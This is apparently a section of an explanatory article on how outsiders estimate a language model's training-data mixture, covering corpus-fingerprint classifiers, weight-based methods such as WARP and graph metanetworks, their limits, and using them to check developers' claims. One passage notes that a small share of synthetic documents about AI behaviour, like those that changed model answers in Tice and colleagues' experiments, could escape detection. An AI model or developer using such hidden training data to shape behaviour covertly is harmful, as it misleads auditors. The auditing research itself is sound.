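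Classifiers can detect differences between public web corpora that people barely notice. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to tell apart passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, all filtered from Common Crawl. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

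Layout accounts for some of the difference. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting cut the two-way accuracy from 87% to 72%. Using word frequencies alone gave an accuracy of 63%.

Language models reproduce these fingerprints almost intact in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different web corpus, and had each generate text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% of passages from the corpora themselves. Such a classifier could reveal which public corpus, and therefore which filter, was used for a row labelled "web" in a mixture table.

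Proportions are harder to recover this way. Mansour and Heckel classified the output of two 1.3-billion-parameter models, one trained on four SlimPajama sources and the other on seven. The counts came close to the true shares for most sources, although the classifier mistook some Common Crawl text for C4. It assigned almost none of the output to arXiv or StackExchange for the model trained on neither. But a near-zero count doesn't prove that a source is absent, because Luo and colleagues also found almost nothing from those two sources in the output of LLaMA, which was trained on both.

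Mansour and Heckel point out the more basic difficulty that if two datasets differ only in how much they take from each source, a single passage could come from either one. Fingerprints are therefore better at showing how developers processed their text than how they weighted it.

### Reading the parameters

Many companies release a model's parameters but not its training data. *WARP* uses the parameters to estimate the data mixture used in fine-tuning, not pretraining. It needs the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, and labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

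The method draws a straight line between the two sets of parameters and picks 15 points along it to stand in for the unknown course of training. At each point, it calculates the small change that training on each domain's samples would make to the parameters, and measures how directly that change points towards the finished model. The change should point there more directly for domains that made up more of the fine-tuning data. A small neural network, trained on fine-tuning runs with known mixtures, then uses these measurements to estimate each domain's share of the data.

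The tests used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The "domains" were labels within a single dataset, such as news topics or review ratings. WARP's average error per share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. Membership inference, which tests whether a model has seen individual texts, gave errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points when the researchers added up its results. Without the trained network, WARP's best error on BERT was 8.6 points, worse than that of membership inference.

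Applying this to pretraining would be difficult because developers rarely publish the random numbers that training starts from. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for these numbers in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. They trained many tiny language models on different mixtures of Shakespeare, Wikipedia and simple short stories, then trained a second network to predict each mixture from the finished parameters alone. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so they designed the second network to ignore such rearrangements. Its estimates of each source's share were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 19.5 for a plain network that took the parameters as a long list.

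The language models had at most 150,000 parameters, and Wolanowsky and colleagues describe the task as a small-scale stand-in for real audits. Repeating it at commercial scale would require training many full-size models with known mixtures, which would cost far more than training the model under investigation.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues search public text for documents that would move a model from its original parameters towards its fine-tuned ones. Training on the documents they found gave 80% accuracy at sorting news articles, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the benchmark they were trying to match. These documents are a useful substitute for the missing data, but they don't show the mixture weights the developer used.

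### What these estimates leave out

Most commercial models that people want to investigate are available only after post-training, which changes what they write. Mansour and Heckel found that assistants given a single token offered to help. Fingerprints persisted in two fine-tuned open models, but accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, and neither model had gone through anything like a leading developer's post-training. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which they tested on openly documented models, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

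The investigator also has to list the domains in advance. If a developer added synthetic documents about how AI systems behave, a classifier with six familiar categories would assign them to one of those, and the estimate would look normal. A similar problem seems to have occurred with Olmo 3. Its mixture has no books or StackExchange posts, yet Luo and colleagues give their true shares as 12.6% and 2.6%, apparently by counting academic PDFs and mathematical web pages under those categories.

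Adding a category helps only if its share is large enough. Luo and colleagues trained small models in which toxic text made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens, and estimated these shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The order is right, but each estimate is two to three percentage points too high. In the alignment experiments by Tice and colleagues, the documents that changed models' answers made up about 1% of the tokens, so an error of this size could easily hide them.

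Even a perfect count of a model's generated text wouldn't give its training weights. When a model generates text without a prompt, the start of each output determines what kind of document it will be, so counting outputs estimates shares of documents, not of tokens. As with IBM's published percentages, the two can differ a lot when some domains have longer documents. Luo and colleagues likewise distinguish the mixture used in training from the one expressed in a model's output, which can differ if the model learns some domains less well.

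Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, proposed estimating a model's training mixture from the text it generates by running a data-mixing law backwards. They didn't have the law's constants for the model they studied, so their experiment used each domain's share of the generated text directly. Their derivation also sets a domain's share equal to e^(−loss), which can't be right in general. If there were only two domains, each with a loss of 2.3, each would get a share of about 10%, leaving 80% of the text unaccounted for.

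An outsider's estimate of the mixture weights leaves out several parts of a full statement of the objective. It doesn't show whether text was new or repeated, or whether a domain was sampled more often or had its loss multiplied. It also omits the order of the training stages, which can greatly change what a model learns. The developer's outer objective is even harder to infer, because developers with different aims can end up with similar weights.

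### Checking what a developer says

Checking a developer's stated figures requires much less precision than recovering undisclosed ones. For five of the six models (those in the comparison table plus LLaMA-7B), the estimated share of code was within about five percentage points of the true share. For the sixth, Amber, it was 18 points too high. If a developer said that code made up 17% of a base model's training text, an estimate of 20% would be little evidence for or against the claim. An estimate of 45% would be a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it would not prove the claim false.

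Comparing two versions of a model may be more reliable than measuring either one alone, because some of the errors should cancel. If a developer says the mixture hasn't changed but the estimated share of toxic text doubles, the claim is worth investigating. Fingerprints could be used to test whether a base model's writing resembles the public corpora named in its European training summary. Tokenizers are best suited to checking claims about languages. Hayase and colleagues found almost no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi in the text behind LLaMA's tokenizer, which fits Meta's statement that the model's Wikipedia data covered languages in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

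Recovered mixtures could also help competitors. In their survey, Chen and colleagues suggest using them as starting points for new mixture searches. If recovery methods become accurate enough for that, secrecy will protect developers less, so they will lose less by publishing the weights.
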